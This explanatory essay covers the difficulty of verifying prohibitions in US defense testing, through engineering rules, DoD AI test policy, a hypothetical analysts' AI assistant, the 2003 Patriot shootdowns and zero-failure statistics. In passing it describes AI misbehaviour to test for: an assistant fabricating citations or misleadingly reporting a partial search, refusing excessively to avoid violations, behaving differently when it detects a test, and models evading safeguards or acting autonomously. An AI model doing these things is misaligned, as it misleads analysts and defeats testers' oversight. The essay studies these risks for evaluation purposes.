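# Verifying prohibitions on system behavior in defense testing

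## What is a "shall not" requirement?

In engineering, a requirement is a binding statement of what a system must do or be. Buyers write requirements before anyone builds the system, and someone later checks the finished product against each one. Most requirements call for something to happen: a radio shall reach a given range, or a truck shall carry a given load. A "shall not" requirement, or prohibition, is met only if a stated event never occurs in any condition of use. For example, a weapon shall not fire without a command, and a computer shall not release a file to a person without clearance. Armed forces need equipment that meets both kinds of requirement, but while a successful trial is strong evidence that the radio reaches its required range, it provides very little evidence that the weapon will never fire without a command.

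*Writing Good Requirements* (Hooks, 1993) sets out the convention that government agencies and industry follow, which uses "shall" for requirements, "will" for statements of fact, and "should" for goals. Hooks adds that writers must be able to verify every "shall", because otherwise nobody can demonstrate compliance. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society, has since turned such advice into a numbered set of rules. Its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) treats a requirement as an obligation, agreed between the parties, that a system perform some function or possess some quality. INCOSE was still selling this fourth version of the guide in July 2026.

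Verification means showing with evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. It differs from validation, which concerns whether the requirements were the right ones. INCOSE (2023), a summary of the guide, reduces the difference to two questions: "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" The four standard ways of verifying are inspection (looking at the product or its documents), analysis (calculating or modeling), demonstration (operating the system to see whether it works) and test (operating it under controlled conditions and measuring the result). INCOSE asks only for evidence that can satisfy the "approving authority", meaning whoever has the power to accept the system, so none of these methods has to provide certainty.

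In the US military, much of this work falls to test and evaluation (T&E), which means trying out a system and judging the results for those who buy and field it. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. Operational testing comes later and has typical military users try a production-representative version under realistic combat conditions. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* is a guide to buying large systems, published by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff. It places developmental testing before Milestone C, the decision that allows low-rate production to begin. Operational testing then precedes the decision to produce at full rate.

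The people who run operational tests are supposed to be independent of the people who want the system bought. Under DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole Department of Defense, each military department has its own operational test agency, which reports directly to the chief of its service. The division of labor is not perfectly clean: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, conducts developmental tests as well. DoD also wants test planning to start early enough to shape "measurable and testable program requirements". (Its glossary keeps the word "verification" for models and simulations. Systems engineers use the word for any requirement on any system, and that wider sense is the useful one here.)

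### The case against "not"

Prohibitions tend not to be measurable and testable, and the standard advice to requirement writers is to avoid them and describe what the system should do instead. INCOSE's Rule 16 is to avoid the word "not", because it implies "not ever", which is "impossible to verify in a finite time". A list of things the system should not do would also have no natural end.

The guide rewrites "The system shall not fail" as an availability of at least 95 percent, or as a mean time between failures of some number of operating hours. Testers can measure either one, but both are much weaker requirements than the original. A system that is available 95 percent of the time can be out of service for 438 hours in a year of continuous operation. If failures occur at a constant rate, a system with a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours has only about a 37 percent chance of operating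 for any given 1,000 hours without a failure.

This rewrite is probably fine for a generator, because the buyer never expected one that doesn't break and mainly wanted to know how often it would. It is less obviously fine for a weapon that must not fire by itself, because it replaces a ban with an allowed rate of such firings. Someone also has to choose that rate, which INCOSE leaves in its example as "xx" hours.

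A second example in the guide, "shall not contain mercury", cannot be verified for a different reason. Every real instrument has a smallest amount it can detect, so confirming that a product contains no mercury would require an instrument of infinite accuracy. INCOSE's replacement limits the mercury exposure of people who come into contact with the product to 0.025 milligrams per cubic meter over eight hours. This version seems better, because the original requirement was presumably meant to prevent poisoning, and a few atoms of mercury would not poison anyone.

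INCOSE's guide allows an exception when someone can verify the "not" unambiguously. For example, "The system shall not be red in color" is acceptable if the writer specifies which shades count as red, because an inspector can then check the paint.

Rule 26 extends the objection from "not" to absolutes in general. INCOSE lists "all", "every", "always" and "never" as words to avoid because, it says, verifying them would take an infinite number of verification activities. Under the rule, "100% availability" becomes at least 98 percent availability during defined operating hours. The rule's heading calls such absolutes unachievable and its explanation adds that they are unverifiable, but a requirement can have one fault without the other. A flashlight with no radio in it never transmits a radio signal. The manufacturer achieves this absolute with no extra effort, and an inspector can confirm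 it by opening the case.

INCOSE's "impossible" is too strong as a general claim. It holds for evidence that testers gather by trying the system out on one occasion after another. Inspection and analysis, which INCOSE also lists as methods, can sometimes cover every occasion at once. How often they can do so for complicated software is a much harder question than the flashlight example suggests.

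### "Can" and "never"

INCOSE also warns against the opposite kind of wording. Rule 10 advises against "be able to" and "be capable of". Suppose testers try a function 100 times and it works once. The builder could argue, correctly on a literal reading, that the system is "able to" perform the function, though the customer would probably not accept this. The profession came to oppose such wording gradually. Thirty years earlier, Hooks had given "The System shall be capable of" as one of the standard openings for a requirement.

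The two complaints are mirror images, and a little logic shows why. Let x stand for any occasion on which someone uses the system. Write S(x) for "the system performs the function on occasion x" and V(x) for "the prohibited event, a violation, happens on occasion x". Then, read literally:

- "can" means that there is at least one x for which S(x) is true;
- "never" means that for every x, V(x) is false.

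One success proves permanently that a system can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't, since the next attempt might work. Saying that a system never does something amounts to denying that it can, in this literal sense of "can", so one violation permanently refutes the claim and no number of clean trials establishes it. Trials are therefore good at demonstrating abilities, but a tester who uses them to confirm a prohibition is trying to demonstrate an inability.

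The difficulty comes from the word "every", which a requirement can imply with or without the word "not". For a system that cites reports, "it never cites a false report" and "it always cites real reports" both imply "every". The same event would refute either one, and testers would have to examine the same occasions to confirm either, so rephrasing in the positive gains nothing. Reading Rule 16 on its own can therefore lead people to blame the "not" by mistake. Although the rewrite of "shall not fail" did remove the "not", the requirement became testable because an average over many hours replaced every hour of operation.

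The "every" is harmless when it covers a short list. INCOSE notes in Rule 32 that "all" is hard to verify unless the writer can define it as a closed set. If a radio has 400 parts, an inspector can confirm that none comes from a banned supplier by checking all 400 entries. The color example works for the same reason, since the product has one coat of paint. Conditions of use can rarely be listed in full, because they include weather, wear, operators' habits, the order in which commands arrive and whatever an enemy thinks of.

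Positive requirements have the same problem more often than they appear to. An example under Rule 10 is a weapon system that "shall be able to store the location of each Ordnance". INCOSE prefers a version in which the system "shall store" the location when a stated condition holds, so that a single success is no longer enough to satisfy the requirement. But taken literally, the new wording applies every time the condition holds, which makes it as hard to confirm by trials as any prohibition. In practice, writers avoid this problem by adding a number. INCOSE asks for measurable performance targets and for ranges instead of exact values, so that a pumping station must deliver 100 liters per second, give or take 10. A requirement that a system perform a stated function, to a stated level, under stated conditions is a capability requirement, and test programs handle this form best.

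### An assistant for intelligence analysts

A hypothetical system shows how these forms differ in practice. An intelligence agency wants an assistant that answers analysts' questions from a library of reports and cites the reports it relies on. The assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on large quantities of text to produce text in reply. The agency writes three requirements:

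- **A.** The assistant shall find the relevant report in at least 80 percent of queries.
- **B.** The assistant shall not cite a report that does not exist.
- **C.** The assistant shall not mislead the analyst about what it did.

Requirement A is a capability requirement. No single success or failure settles whether the assistant meets it, but evidence accumulates over many queries. If testers randomly sample 500 real analyst queries and the assistant finds the right report for 430 of them, the agency has good grounds for accepting A. "Relevant" is on INCOSE's list of vague adjectives, so the agency might have experienced analysts mark the correct report for each query before the test begins. It also has to decide which analysts' queries count, because results on queries from the Europe desk may be weak evidence of performance on questions about shipping. Ordinary test design can handle both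 problems.

Requirement B concerns fabrication, the presentation of invented content as fact. A violation is easy to spot in any single answer if "exist" means "appear in the library's catalog", because a clerk or a short program can look up each citation. But there are too many possible questions to check every answer. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 strings of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only one in 10^60 were a sensible question, 10^20 questions would remain, and the assistant's answer may also depend on the earlier conversation and on which reports the library holds that day. If 500 test queries produce no false citations, the agency can use statistics to estimate how frequent they could still be, but B as written permits none.

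Like other prohibitions, B can also be met by doing nothing. An assistant that declines every question never cites a false report. A builder under pressure to meet B could make the assistant refuse more often, which would make it do worse on A. The agency therefore needs to judge B together with A, however good the evidence for B is.

Requirement C is hard to judge even in a single case. Suppose the assistant searches 40 reports out of 2,000, finds nothing and answers, "I found no report on this subject." The sentence is true, but an analyst would probably take it to mean that the library holds nothing, and might drop a line of inquiry as a result. To decide whether the answer violates C, a tester needs a record of what the assistant searched and a ruling on what a reasonable analyst would infer. Two careful testers could disagree even with the same record. INCOSE associates such differences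 in interpretation among objective observers with unverifiable requirements. More trials would not resolve the disagreement. The agency would first have to decide what counts as misleading, and would then face the same unlimited range of occasions that makes B hard. It could narrow both prohibitions into something testers can check, but the narrower versions would guarantee less than the agency originally asked for.

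## Why does defense testing measure what a system can do?

An intelligence agency that put its assistant through the US military's test process would learn a lot about requirement A, finding the right report. It would probably learn much less about B and C, the bans on citing reports that don't exist and on misleading the analyst. Part of the reason is the purpose Congress set for operational testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees such testing across the services, draws authority from laws passed in 1983 and 1986. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says those laws aim to field weapons that work in combat, whatever other priorities compete in the purchase. A weapon that doesn't work fails to do something it should, so the process tests for that kind of failure first.

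### Four measures of performance

Operational testers judge a system on up to four qualities, and DoD defines every one of them as a matter of degree:

- Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions.
- Suitability is the degree to which forces can put the system into field use and keep it there satisfactorily.
- Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission.
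- Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade its target.

A single violation breaks a prohibition. But under DoD's definitions, if a gun fired one shot without a command, the shot would count mainly against suitability, where safety is eighth in a list of 15 considerations that also includes transportability, documentation and habitability. The shot could still end the program, but testers would weigh it with their other results to reach an overall judgment, and the definition doesn't make any single event decisive.

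Lenient testers do not explain the focus on capability. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four effective. Over the previous nine years, it found 89 of 167 effective. Suitability results were worse, with three of 13 systems passing. DOT&E mostly cites things that a system failed to do: it could not complete a primary mission, broke down too often, or did poorly against some of its intended targets. It also cites safety problems as a reason for poor suitability, along with shortfalls in reliability and training.

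### Few trials, chosen by mission

Every major test program has a master plan. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (Manual 5000.100, 2024) sets out what goes into one. Planners describe the "mission threads" of the units that will use the system, meaning the steps of a mission from start to end. They also draw on a document that lists the system's modes of operation and how often each will probably occur. This approach is sensible for learning how a system will do in typical use, but it is poor at finding rare violations. If planners allot trials in proportion to expected use, a condition that arises once in 1,000 missions will probably get no trial. DoD does require testers to include extreme conditions and the full range of expected threats, but they can only test conditions that someone has thought of.

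The plan ties each decision about the program to criteria that the system, in the words of the Department of Defense, "needs to meet" before the program can continue. These criteria are based on thresholds and objectives, which are both levels for the system to reach. A threshold is the lowest acceptable value, and an objective is the value the buyer hopes for. For example, a radar might have a threshold of detecting a given target at 100 kilometers and an objective of 150. A buyer could fit a prohibition into the same form by setting a threshold of zero violations, but that threshold is meaningless without a stated number of trials, and the easiest way to meet it is to run a short test.

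Short tests are common because trials are expensive. Missile tests use up missiles, and a realistic exercise needs ranges, aircraft, trained crews and a stand-in for the enemy. DOT&E calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible". The law requires live-fire tests of complete, combat-loaded systems but lets the Secretary of Defense waive them where they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. A program with a waiver relies on component tests, simulation and combat data.

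A few trials are often enough to show that a system meets a capability requirement. Suppose a missile hits its target in all ten of its test firings. A missile that hits only half the time would do this in about one of every 1,000 such ten-shot tests, so the buyer can be confident that this one hits more often. But the same ten firings provide almost no evidence about whether a fault sends one missile in 10,000 back toward the launcher.

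Simulation can multiply the number of trials, and DOT&E wants more of it, but the office also insists on checking each simulation against real results. It rejected only two plans in fiscal year 2025, one master plan and one test plan, and both lacked the resources for this checking. Simulation can also miss rare violations because it reproduces only the causes of failure that its builders knew about or happened to include.

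Even the live tests that take place can leave out the conditions that matter most for a prohibition. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations that year, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations it found included safety restrictions, networks that were off limits to simulated cyberattacks, and uses of the system that nobody tried. Safety restrictions remove some of the situations in which a violation might happen, but they are hard to object to, since a range officer should not let a weapon behave dangerously near people to see whether it will.

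Operational testers share responsibility for hazards with other specialists in DoD. Programs may need separate certifications, such as safety, airworthiness, interoperability and nuclear certification. The program manager determines which ones a system needs and brings the certifying authorities into the test team. Safety engineers have their own standard, MIL-STD-882E, for finding hazards and judging their risk. This division of work is reasonable because an engineer studying a firing circuit can look for ways it might close by accident, which ten successful firings would not reveal. The operational testers can then concentrate on performance.

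The arrangement works less well for an event that is neither a failed mission nor a recognized hazard. For example, a citation to a nonexistent report injures nobody directly and damages no equipment, and the analyst who receives it may still finish the task on time and be satisfied. No authority on DoD's list of examples certifies that a system doesn't fabricate information. The agency could write the prohibition into its contract and require its own test, but it would have to develop much of what a safety program already has.

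### What the rules say about unwanted behavior

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued separate rules for testing AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). According to the manual, programmers write the decision logic of conventional software by hand, whereas an AI model derives its logic from patterns in training data, and its performance can depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Testers must therefore keep a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must include examples unlike the training data and should allow for incorrect inputs.

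Two provisions come close to addressing prohibitions. Testers must evaluate "how often the system performed unintended tasks", and they must characterize emergent behavior, which DoD defines as unexpected patterns or actions that nobody explicitly programmed. Both provisions are useful, but neither requires evidence that a particular behavior is absent. The first appears in a sentence about accuracy, next to response time and workload, and calls for a frequency. A test team that reports two unintended tasks in 500 has complied, and the manual sets no maximum acceptable frequency. The second requires testers only to describe the emergent behavior they observed.

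The Department of Defense adds some protections that don't depend on counting. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected bounds, such as an enemy tampering with its data. Evaluators assess whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Test organizations must also support monitoring of fielded systems, including automated alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. With these provisions, the department accepts that tests will miss some unwanted behavior.

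The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes, and generative AI produces text, images or other content, so the exclusion covers every modern chatbot. DoD promised an update once test procedures for these systems had matured. The manual still tells planners to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, even though it excludes the systems best known for hallucinating.

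The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September 2025. It is non-binding guidance, but it states the problem more plainly than the binding rules do. Section 4.2.5 says that it is far easier to prove that something exists than to prove that it doesn't, and that "proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist". For the same reason, it is easier to show that a system can do something than to show that it never will. According to the guidebook, autonomy makes proving safety harder because it removes the independent layer of protection that a human operator used to provide. Operators spend years learning to avoid the dangers of their equipment. Without them, that responsibility moves to the people who design, build and test the system.

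The guidebook also acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable, and that programs do not spell out ethical conduct in a form that anyone can test. For safety, it recommends many methods, most of which go beyond ordinary trials. These include mathematical proof about software, run-time assurance (a simple monitor that can override the complex system) and assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use).

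One of its examples describes an autonomous system that commanders want for an upcoming operation. Testers have not covered some of the expected conditions, and the system has already done unintended things several times. Sending it at once might save lives. The Department of Defense does not say whether using it would be ethical.

The guidebook also excludes the agency's assistant, because the assistant only writes. The guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world and leaves out "human decision aids that do not physically act". The AI manual excludes the assistant because it is generative. DoD's general instruction on operational testing, with its four measures, would still apply.

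### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defense system had been tested and upgraded for many years, and used in one war, before it killed three friendly airmen in the spring of 2003. A Patriot unit has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software sorts the objects on the radar into categories, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, largely by how they move. In automatic mode, it can engage a target unless an operator intervenes. The designers had good reasons to automate, because incoming ballistic missiles leave a crew very little time to react.

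On March 23, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its accident summary on Tornado ZG710 (2004), found that the system's criteria for recognizing such missiles were generic, based on the many types available around the world. The Patriot crew had also queried the aircraft's identification equipment and received no reply.

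On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but no one was hurt.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technical matters, reviewed the Patriot system. Its report summary, *Patriot System Performance* (2005), counts eight of the Patriots' nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, an excellent result for the capability the Army had bought. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theater with some 60 Patriot units. This gave the Patriots millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, enough, the task force pointed out, that even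 a very improbable error could end in a shootdown.

Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. No operational test includes anywhere near 20,000 sorties past a Patriot battery, but this alone does not show that the errors were too rare for testing to catch.

That is only partly right, because people had seen warning signs. The task force found that the electronic identification system, which is supposed to tell friend from foe, had performed very poorly in the war and poorly in many training exercises beforehand. It was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army over several decades, gives a similar account of the software in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking. The Army did not correct the problem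 or teach crews about it in training, where they learned to trust the automation.

The tests had therefore covered interception well and had found at least one of the faults behind the shootdowns. But they seem not to have reproduced the conditions of 2003, when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, there were very few enemy missiles, and Patriot units had poor access to information from the rest of the air defense network. The task force thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for that war. Planning tests around the expected mission would tend to produce this kind of gap.

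If the requirement is that the Patriot shall not engage friendly aircraft, a single misclassification that would have led to a launch shows that the system does not meet it. When the system is tested against a threshold for effectiveness, the same misclassification is one deficiency among others, to be recorded and perhaps fixed in a later version of the software. A known fault can therefore stay in a system that passes its tests.

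If a strict ban had made the Patriot hold its fire whenever it was unsure of a target's identity, the system would have shot down fewer friendly aircraft, but it might also have let a ballistic missile through to the troops it was protecting. The assistant that avoids false citations by refusing to answer has the same problem. The task force recommended better identification and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, rather than a ban on engaging uncertain targets. Hawley's work suggests that the training matters most, because people who spend their days watching a machine that is nearly always right are poorly prepared to notice its mistakes.

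### Faster fielding since 2025

Since 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has set out to field new systems much faster, and AI systems fastest of all. In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026) made military "AI dominance" its goal and aimed to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it.

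The officials behind this policy argue that delay is dangerous. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth lists test and evaluation, data sharing and contracting among the areas where barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables in the AI era", and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told GovCIO Media that "speed defines victory". On this view, a force that adopts a tool early learns from using it and improves sooner than its enemy, while waiting for complete evidence leaves its people fighting with older equipment. The vendor may also replace a model before the force finishes testing it.

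This argument is strong where capability is concerned. If a new model finds the right report less often than the old one did, analysts will notice within days and can complain or switch back, so ordinary use tests what a system can do quickly and at fairly low cost. Rare violations don't provide the same feedback. An analyst who believes a false citation doesn't report it, and a fault that appears once in 20,000 uses may stay hidden until it does harm. Frequent replacement adds to the problem because a new version may behave differently from the model with the clean record, so much of the counting has to start again.

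It is not obvious how much testing the board could waive. The board cannot waive the statutes that give DOT&E its authority, but it may be able to waive detailed procedures. For example, the instruction to evaluate how often a system performs unintended tasks appears in a department manual, and the board could probably set it aside where no statute requires the same thing.

In June the White House extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, replaced its Biden-era predecessor. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) described the change as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. But the new memorandum also orders updated rules on testing and risk management and keeps oversight tied to reliability and accountability, according to CADE's *White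 House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), identifies the memorandum's framework as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The firm expects these to become contract requirements and expects the Pentagon to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons soon. What happens to prohibitions will depend largely on what vendors must demonstrate under those rules and contracts.

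The office that oversees operational testing (DOT&E) has meanwhile shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any functions that the law did not require or that duplicated others, and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025.

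Not all of that drop means less scrutiny. DOT&E says it reviewed the list against criteria such as cost, congressional interest and military importance, and merged some entries to reflect how it was already working. GAO agrees that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but it also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

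The effect may be greatest on programs that use the "middle tier", a fast route for buying new equipment that bypasses some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to expand this work. According to Scanlon, GAO worries that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, which are the qualities defense testing was built to measure. If testers lack the time to document whether a weapon does its job, they are unlikely to have time to search for rare prohibited behavior.

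Outsiders can also see less of what testers find. By late August 2026, DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a letter of protest from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who consider transparency about safety and effectiveness one of the office's most important functions. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office save money, while critics expect them to lead to costly mistakes.

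GAO found that the office overseeing the Defense Department's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

The written rules are also due to change. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners. It wants to remove the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from a system's whole life, including early use in the field. GAO had separately recommended revising policies so that testers are involved earlier and testing happens in repeated rounds with continuing input from users. More data would help with verifying prohibitions, because a violation could appear during any hour of use, but it would help much less if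 nobody recorded the violations.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose, among other things, past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behavior by their models. The companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful technology "without commonsense guardrails in place", while Banks spoke of insider threats and of adversaries who steal sensitive technology.

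The bill was still a proposal on October 8, when Vincent's report appeared. Under the bill, evidence would come from development and use instead of staged trials, an approach that suits rare events better than most of what the test manuals require. Its weakness is that it relies on companies to report on themselves. A company would have seven days to report worrying conduct by a model, but that period would begin only once the company had discovered that the conduct was material.

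## How many trials would show that something almost never happens?

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of statement about what a program does, which Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen, for example that a program will eventually finish. "Safety" here does not refer specifically to injury, so "the program never prints the letter Q" is a safety property.

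*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the idea precisely. It treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation can make it acceptable. Formally, for every run not in P, there is some number i such that any run with the same first i states is also outside P.

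Requirement B, the ban on citing reports that don't exist, fits this definition because the violation happens in a particular answer and nothing the assistant does later can undo it. "The assistant shall reply within ten seconds" also fits, although it is worded positively, because after ten seconds without a reply the failure is permanent. "The assistant shall eventually reply" is a liveness property because the reply could still come no matter how long the analyst has waited. Requirement C is harder to classify because two testers may disagree about when, or whether, the assistant misled someone.

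As with other prohibitions, a finite run can refute a safety property but can't confirm it, since the next step might violate it. Lamport studied programs that run several processes at once. Two processes of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders, and a fault might appear in only one of them. Lamport considered exhaustive testing of such programs impossible and developed a method of proof instead.

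Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of the field, had made the more general point a few years earlier that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testers can try them all. Even if testers could try every possible question on the analysts' assistant, they couldn't rule out false citations, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The same question can produce a real citation one time and a false one the next.

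Testers therefore have to settle for a weaker claim, that violations are rarer than some stated rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of producing a violation, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that a single trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 5 percent or less, a system with violation rate p would rarely have produced such a good result, and testers can exclude p, and every higher rate, at 95 percent confidence. The number of clean trials they need is given by

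(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is about 3/n, which is known as the zero-failure bound.

Requirement A allows the assistant to fail in up to 20 percent of queries. Fourteen successes in a row are enough to support it, because an assistant that failed 20 percent of the time would have a probability of only 0.8^14, or about 0.044, of producing them. For B, the agency first has to choose a failure rate it would tolerate. The table shows how many trials each choice would require and how many failures it would still allow if analysts send the assistant 100,000 queries a day.

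| Rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Violations per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (requirement A) | 14 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 every ten days |

A test of 500 queries with no false citations excludes only rates above about 0.6 percent, so the assistant could pass it and still produce nearly 600 false citations a day. At the same confidence, the ten successful missile firings in the earlier example exclude only failure rates above 26 percent. In 2003, the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, and excluding a rate like that would take about 61,000 sorties without such an error.

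Once the agency states both requirements as rates, the formula treats them identically. If A required success in 99.9 percent of queries, it would need 2,995 straight successes, the same number B needs at 1 in 1,000. If B allowed false citations in a fifth of all answers, 14 clean trials would be enough. Prohibitions take many trials to test because people who write "shall not" usually have a very small rate in mind. B literally permits a rate of zero, and the number of trials grows without limit as p approaches zero.

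The 95 percent describes the test, not the probability that the system's true rate is below the limit. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the 2,995-trial test about one time in 20. Good systems can also fail. An assistant that fabricates a citation once in 10,000 answers, a tenth of the agency's limit, has about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false citation during the test.

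If the agency wants to allow for one violation, it should decide so before testing and plan for about 4,740 trials to exclude the same rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead that testers plan for 2,995 trials, see one violation, and extend the test to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. An assistant with a true violation rate of 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no violations in 2,995 trials or one in 4,740, so its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. If the builder fixes the fault and the testers continue the same count, the calculation no longer applies, because they are testing a different system.

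### What has to be true of the trials

These figures are the cheapest case. They depend on four assumptions, and testing a real system usually strains all of them.

The trials have to be independent. Testers often write a few dozen questions and produce thousands of variants by changing names and dates. If the outcome depends mostly on the underlying question, 3,000 variants of 30 questions provide about as much evidence as 30 trials, and finding no violations rules out only violation rates above roughly 1 in 10. Long conversations cause a similar problem, since an early answer influences all the later ones.

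Testers also have to draw the trials in the same proportions as real use. The assistant might fabricate citations in 1 percent of its answers about shipping and in no others, while only one question in 1,000 concerns shipping. A test of 2,995 typical queries would include about three on shipping and would have a 97 percent chance of showing no fabrications. If a naval crisis then made half of all questions about shipping, the unchanged assistant would produce 500 false citations a day.

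*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that software has a reliability only in a particular environment, citing operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Military users find it especially hard to sample from the environment in which a system will be used. *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989), a study of software for the missile shield that the United States was then planning, assumed that nobody could conduct full-scale operational tests of it in the usual way. Tests also fail to represent actual use if an enemy deliberately chooses inputs to cause a violation, or if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

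The system must stay the same. A repair can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a bad repair might do has no upper limit. In their view, testing can build confidence in a repair only if the software runs for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. An agency whose vendor replaces its model every few weeks faces this problem with each replacement. Even if the model doesn't change, the system does if the library adds reports every day.

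Finally, the calculation assumes that checkers notice every violation. If they catch only half of the false citations, 2,995 apparently clean trials rule out only rates of 1 in 500 or higher, instead of 1 in 1,000. If they catch a tenth, the figure is 1 in 100. If they never recognize some kind of violation, no number of trials provides any evidence about it.

Noticing violations may also be most of the work. At 100,000 queries a day, the agency could put 3 million test queries through the assistant in 30 days, or faster with more computers, and a short program could look up every citation in the catalog. No such program exists for Requirement C. If a person needs ten minutes to decide whether an answer was misleading, checking 2,995 answers would take about 500 hours, and checking 3 million would take about 250 working years.

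In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and observed that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The limiting factor is now more often whether testers can trust the simulation and the "oracle", the testers' term for whatever judges each output right or wrong.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before developers of language models did. Civil aviation commonly requires that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once per billion flight hours. This requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

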